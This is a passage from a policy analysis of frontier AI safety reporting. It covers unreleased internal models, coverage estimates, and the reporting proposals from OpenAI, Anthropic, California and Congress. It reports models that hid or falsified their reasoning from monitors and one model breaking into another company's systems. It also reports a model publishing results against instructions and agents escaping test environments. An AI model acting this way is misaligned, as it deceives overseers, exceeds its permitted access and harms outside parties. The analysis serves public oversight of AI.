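The commitment is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track each case belongs on. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened. OpenAI hopes other developers will adopt similar standards and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

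### Employees' accounts in November 2026

Mills's report, which Axios published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

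The sources in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026) disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep the strongest models in-house and sell only products built on them, but researchers warned that internal testing and use also carry risks.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to the spokesperson, the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to how its own staff use a model. Anthropic also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that it has much stronger models in-house.

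The article's many sources make it good evidence that the debate is real, but it is much weaker evidence about any one model because the sources are anonymous and it gives no test results. It also mostly discusses the two companies together, so a claim about "the most advanced internal models" could be true of only one company's models. In the coverage formula, r(i) would still be 0 for these models under any rule that requires findings about a named model.

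Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

The usual coverage figures count only released models, so they wouldn't show if companies started keeping their best models in-house. Suppose a developer builds five frontier models a year and releases all of them with system cards. If it then keeps the two strongest for its own staff and doesn't report on them, coverage of its public releases is still 100%. Coverage of all five models falls to 60%, but an outsider who doesn't know about the two unreleased models can't calculate that figure.

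### Why the known models are only a minimum

Outsiders hear about an unreleased model when something goes wrong, when someone talks to a journalist or when the developer decides to mention it. A model that does its work quietly and never comes up in a public document doesn't appear in any count. If n unreleased models are publicly known, and a share p of all such models ever becomes known, the true number is:

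N = n / p

The table lists six models that nobody outside the companies could buy. If half of all such models become known, there were 12 in total, and if a tenth do, there were 60. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but it is probably well below 100%. OpenAI mentioned several research models and described one in detail, and Anthropic mentioned "many" exploratory versions and described one.

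There may be fewer than six distinct models. Anthropic's July test model was its latest at the time, and Model 2 is stronger than Mythos 5, so the July model and Model 2 could be the same. The mathematics model could also be one that OpenAI has mentioned elsewhere. Without names or version numbers, outsiders can't match one disclosure to another.

The known models are also unrepresentative of the rest. Models discovered through incidents probably behave worse than average, and ones disclosed through mathematical results are probably more capable than average. The table includes no models from Google, Meta or xAI, which may reflect what those companies disclose more than what they have built.

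### Whether developers should report on internal models

The best argument for reporting on these models is that they already affect people outside the company. Internal Model 1 broke into another company's systems, and the people whose data it reached had never chosen to use it. In one less harmful case, OpenAI's unreleased long-horizon model posted a new training method to a public contest, although it had been told to share its results only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but six later record-setting entries cited it, so the model influenced public research before the public had any information about its safety.

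A report on a released version can't fully substitute for one on internal use, because companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards. OpenAI found that Internal Model 1's test environment lacked protections that its customers' products have. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A system card that described only the version with such protections would badly understate the risk of using the model internally without them.

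Internal models also help build their successors. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic believes this makes its AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. An undetected flaw in a model that writes code or training data could carry over to the next model, whose system card might not mention the flaw's origin. In a September essay, OpenAI predicted, "based on internal results" that outsiders have not seen, that AI systems would increasingly drive their own development.

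Security is a good reason to delay publishing some of this information. Describing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into. But the case for delay weakens once the flaw is fixed, and security rarely requires a company to hide a model's existence.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold basic facts. A developer may fairly want to hide how it trained a model, and news of a much stronger model could push rivals to move faster. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both advertised mathematical results from unreleased models, and competitors can learn a good deal about the models' abilities from those results. A company that publishes a model's proofs can't easily cite secrecy as a reason to withhold a short account of its safety tests.

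The strongest argument for not reporting on internal models is that many are unfinished. Developers use most of their research computing for experiments and other work besides final training runs, and reports on every experimental version would give readers too many results that further training would soon make obsolete. A developer could instead report on a model once its staff begin relying on it for real work. That rule would have covered the long-horizon model, but it might have missed Internal Model 1, which was still being tested when it did the most damage. Extending the rule to any highly capable model that can run code and use tools during testing would have covered both, but it would also require many more reports on models that never cause trouble.

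## Proposals to widen what must be reported

American law gives the public no right to a safety report on a model that a company uses only in-house. During 2026, California's government, two leading developers, an advocacy group and members of both parties in Congress proposed ways to widen reporting. None had become law by the end of November.

The two most detailed plans come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both have to follow them. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later and has since turned it into a draft bill. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations in September after AI agents broke out of test environments. Some of the measures he asked about were in a bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*,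 2026).

| Proposal | Sponsor | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Framework and draft federal bill | Anthropic | Private draft, shared with members of Congress |
| Democratic Governance of Frontier AI | OpenAI | Published blueprint |
| Great American AI Act | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Draft released for comment in June |
| Foundation model transparency bill | Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs | Introduced in the House |
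| AI Systems Transparency Act | Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond | California's Government Operations Agency | Non-binding recommendations |
| Disclosure of AI's role in building new models | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Published proposal |

California's plan has the best political prospects. Newsom released it on 18 November, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers (quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). But a law passed in 2027 wouldn't normally take effect until January 2028. Wiblin, a podcast host who is campaigning for the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that legislators could bring that date forward with a two-thirds vote or a special session.

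### Who has to report

California requires safety results from developers that have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue from any source. Anthropic proposes lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and covering developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Epoch AI's June 2025 list has 33 models above the lower compute threshold, compared with two whose central compute estimates exceed 10^26 FLOP, though some of the 33 come from developers too small for the proposal to cover.

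The spending test would probably cover the start-up in case D of the earlier invented examples, which earns $100 million a year but spent about $480 million on one training run. If the run and the research behind it took place within a year, the start-up's research spending that year would exceed $1 billion if the run made up less than 48% of it. Final runs made up between 10% and 23% of spending on research computing at the three developers with published estimates, and their share would be smaller if salaries were included.

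Counting only AI revenue could exclude some large companies. A phone maker with $50 billion in sales might train a very large model for its own handsets and earn nothing directly from AI. California would treat the company as a large developer, but Anthropic's test would cover it only if it spent enough on AI research.

Anthropic's earlier proposal had a much lower revenue threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers drafting California's current law raised its revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

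Some proposals rely less on size. Experts advising Newsom recommended in 2025 that thresholds combine a model's capabilities, its commercial use and its level of risk (Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*). A test based on use could cover a small but popular model like B. However, developers can't know before release how many users a model will have, so they might not have to report on it until long after launch.

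Two of the bills in Congress would put the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, in charge of disclosure. The Beyer bill would require developers to disclose training compute and details of their data and testing, but it exempts "fully open-source" models (FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*). The Senate bill covers both open and closed models and would require developers to update their disclosures for each new or substantially changed model (WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*). Both bills cover more than catastrophic risk, so a disclosure could satisfy either bill and still contain little about dangerous capabilities.

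### What makes a report due

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, even if it had released nothing new. The report would cover every model the developer serves to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" model it uses internally.

Comparing an internal model's risk with that of the developer's public models could create a loophole. If a public model can already help with serious cyberattacks, an internal model that is somewhat better at them may not count as substantially riskier. So as public models become more dangerous, developers can more easily leave internal ones out of their reports. A fixed test, such as a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework, would avoid this.

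Anthropic's proposed rule for system cards is narrower than California's rule for transparency reports. In its summary, Anthropic calls for a card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds a major capability. The detailed provision requires a card only for a generally available model that is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The comparison applies to four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research.

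OpenAI could have used this rule to justify publishing no system card for GPT-4.1, since it considered the model weaker than its reasoning models. The clause on weaker safeguards might still have required a card, but outsiders couldn't have known without seeing safety results. The rule also wouldn't have required a card for Claude Mythos Preview while only selected partners could use it, although California would normally count such access as deployment.

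Proposals from OpenAI and California would both extend outside checks to internal models but send the findings to officials. OpenAI wants certified organisations to periodically assess developers, including their "highly capable internal deployments", and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. California would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

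The proposals also differ on which incidents a developer must report. California's recommendations cover any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, and shorten the usual deadline from 15 days to two. Anthropic would keep the 15-day deadline and count loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring could also qualify. OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under Anthropic's definition. OpenAI's blueprint covers incidents "involving deployed models", which could exclude the research prototype's part in the attack.

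### How AI is used to build AI

Some proposals concern how developers use AI in their own research. Their sponsors worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human input. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), this would give the federal government a closer look at that work.

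Under California's recommendations, developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. Wiblin notes that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies can't avoid by relabelling their work.

Writing that definition would be difficult. Suppose AI agents use 5% of a developer's computing power to write code and plan experiments, and the experiments they launch use another 40%. The developer could report 5% or 45%, depending on whether the experiments count. A 20% cap would require deep cuts if they count and have no effect if they don't.

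These figures could help outsiders measure coverage even though they contain no safety findings. Estimates of the share of research computing that goes into final training runs exist for only three developers and are based on spending. If developers published the actual shares, outsiders could calculate the most that release reports could cover. But California's plan appears to have developers send the figures to the state, and a developer could complete such a report without naming any model.

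### Registering large training runs

A register of training runs would record large models before their developers decided whether to release them. The United States briefly had a similar reporting rule. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing training of general-purpose models that used more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report who held the model weights, how the weights were protected and what their safety tests had found.

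The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and power of very large computing clusters. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting the information every quarter, but the rule was unfinished when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The reports were for officials, so by themselves they added nothing to published safety reporting.

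The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have imposed duties before training too, including safety protocols and a way to shut the model down. Legislators left these out of the 2025 law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under that law, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a large enough model (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)), but it doesn't have to announce that training has begun.

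A public register could start from that moment. If the hypothetical developer in the previous section had registered the runs behind all five of its frontier models, outsiders could have seen that the two it kept in-house had no report and calculated coverage of 60%. To interpret that figure, they would also need to know whether the two runs had failed or produced models that staff used every day, so each entry should record what became of the run.

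The register would be short. At $160 million per run, even a developer that spent $5 billion a year only on runs of 10^26 FLOP would add about 31 entries a year. Later training would be harder to handle, because a developer could greatly improve a registered model with another 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold for a new entry. The register would need a rule for updating an entry after such a change. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposes such a register.

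### Checking and publishing what officials receive

Legislators could require that more of the information developers already give officials be published, or that independent experts check it. Under Anthropic's framework, an independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and get access to the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review covering whether the redactions were appropriate and any disagreements with the report's main claims. The public still couldn't read the redacted passages.

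OpenAI proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before their public release. Developers would publish the findings and their response, but CAISI couldn't stop a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without findings. This is still more than the federal government currently asks for. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release (Cravath 2026).

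In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. The state must publish its criteria for the organisations by May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by December 2027. Newsom also asked his advisers whether transparency reports should need outside verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

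An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Anthropic would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, but Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* warns that Anthropic's draft bill could still let developers pay them. California's advisers suggest that officials could assign evaluators instead of letting companies choose them. Anthropic similarly suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators, particularly in high-stakes cases.

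### The companies' interest in their own drafts

OpenAI and Anthropic know a great deal about how models are built and tested, but they also have a stake in the rules. Anthropic already publishes periodic risk reports, so a law requiring them would add little work for Anthropic and could add much more for a competitor. When announcing a donation to the political group Public First Action, Anthropic called its framework the strongest policy proposal from any leading developer or policymaker.

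Both companies also want federal law to replace some state laws. Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, OpenAI wants Congress to override state rules that cover the same frontier risks. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that building on existing state laws should make a single national system easier to establish.

In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Its draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). If the bill uses the framework's rule for system cards, some new models would no longer need the individual reports that California now requires. The public would get regular company-wide reports but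 could lose detail about individual releases.

Anthropic's draft law is more than an attempt to avoid regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had gone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

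A draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require audits, incident reports and more transparency about cybersecurity risks, but it would also suspend state laws on model development for three years (Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*).

Even a strong federal law could reduce coverage for a while. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that if Congress enacts OpenAI's plan, it could override state laws immediately, before there are agreed ways to measure loss of control and self-improvement or a system for certifying assessors. A safer law would keep state reporting duties in force until their federal replacements were working.

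Independent research on these questions also has links to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, argues that early decisions, such as which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be, will shape the state's approach for years. It also concludes that California must strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

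One of its writers, Tino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and publicly welcomed California's recommendations. Another writer now works for California's emergency services office, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report lists these moves and notes that all three people finished working on it before they moved. These links don't discredit its conclusions, but few people with the necessary expertise are independent of both companies and regulators.

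### What the six invented models would gain

The table shows how the main proposals would apply to the six models from the earlier section on the law, assuming that Anthropic's "covered models" are those above 10^25 FLOP, that OpenAI's blueprint keeps the states' 10^26 threshold, and that a register of training runs would be public.

| Case | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | California's recommendations | Register of runs above 10^26 FLOP |
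|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Large public model | Risk report, plus a system card if it is materially more capable | Transparency report and federal test findings | Current report, with outside checks | Listed |
| B. Small model trained on A's outputs | Risk report | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Not listed |
| C. Internal model as large as A | Risk report if "substantially riskier" | Findings for officials | Findings for officials | Listed |
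| D. Start-up's large public model | Probably a risk report | Possibly safety results | Probably no change | Listed |
| E. Update of A | Risk report, plus a system card if it is materially more capable | Depends on the rule for retesting | Probably no change | Depends on the rule for later training |
| F. Chinese open-weight model | Only if its developer is large enough | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Not listed |

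Under current state law, the public is certain to get safety results only for A and might get them for E. Anthropic's framework would add B and probably D, and could add C and F. It would add B because the six-monthly report has to cover every model the developer serves, however small. But B might get only a sentence in a long document, which wouldn't count as a report under a strict rule.

F depends on the size of its developer. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed research computing costs far below Anthropic's $1 billion threshold, but a large Chinese technology company could easily exceed it.

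California's recommendations would give the state much stronger powers, but they would not clearly add a public safety report for any of the six models. Officials would learn far more about C, possibly without any of it becoming public. The state could change this by including public reports in the transparency standards it plans to write.

### Objections and replies

Reporting could be expensive for small companies. If a full set of tests and a report cost $1 million, that would add about 0.6% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, 6% at 10^25 and 16% for B. Company-wide reports could keep the cost down by covering small models briefly and testing them fully only where there is reason for concern. The Beyer bill would also give small and new companies a three-month grace period and a technical expert to meet with.

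Companies also worry that reports will reveal dangerous information or trade secrets. The main proposals allow redactions, and Anthropic's framework would require developers to note the nature of each one. The framework also bars evaluators from revealing a model's architecture, cost or size, so outsiders would still have to estimate training compute. The Beyer bill would make that figure public. A broad range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, would reveal less to competitors than an exact figure and still show which legal thresholds apply.

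Mandatory reports can turn into boilerplate, with lawyers copying vague paragraphs from one to the next. To prevent this, Anthropic proposes that someone reading the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. This is a demanding test, and it needs a good evaluator who has seen both the public version and that information to judge whether a report passes. State standards would also help, because companies could no longer make compliance easier by writing vague rules for themselves.

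A more serious difficulty is that officials may lack the staff to read the reports or test the models. Suppose five developers each release ten models a year, and a government team needs a month to test one. Two teams could test 24 of the 50. Under OpenAI's plan, the other 26 could go on sale without any findings. California has a similar problem, because there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth. Publishing the reports would ease the shortage somewhat, since universities and rival companies could read them too, but outsiders can't test a model without access to it.

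Some developers will remain beyond the law's reach. California can regulate companies that do business there, within limits, but anyone can download an open-weight model published abroad. OpenAI suggests barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation. This would give a foreign developer a reason to cooperate if it wanted government customers, but F's developer might not want them. Companies the law does cover could challenge it in court, and Wiblin expects them to argue that it violates free speech or regulates activity outside California. Legislators could reduce the free-speech risk by asking for specific facts and test results instead of broad opinions about danger.

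### A public list of covered models

Most of these proposals would produce more reports, but outsiders still would not know how many models lacked one. A public list of covered models would supply that number. Each entry could give the model's name or code, its developer, the date training began, its parent model and whether it was in public or internal use, with a link to any safety report. When a model had no report, outsiders could then tell whether the developer might have broken the law or the law didn't cover that model. They could also see whether two disclosures about unnamed internal models described the same one.

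Among the main proposals, Anthropic's framework comes closest to requiring a public list of models. A short provision would require each developer's published safety framework to identify the models it applies to, and combining these documents would produce a rough list. Anthropic doesn't specify whether developers would have to name internal models or how soon they would have to add new ones. The EU plans to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it would probably not include internal models.

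Secrecy is a weaker objection to a list than to a full report, because a code name and a compute range reveal little about how a model works. If a model's existence were itself commercially sensitive, the developer could tell officials at once and have the entry published six months later.

The list would be useful only if it were nearly complete. If it has L models, q of them have public reports, and a share m of all covered models is missing from it and has no reports, true coverage is:

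C = q(1 − m) / L

With 40 models on the list and 22 reports, coverage appears to be 55%. If a fifth of all covered models are missing from the list, actual coverage is 44%. The missing models would probably include the ones a developer least wanted to discuss. An auditor could look for them by comparing the list with the developer's records of large training runs and of the models its staff use. This would be much quicker than testing every model, so a state with few evaluators could start with this check.
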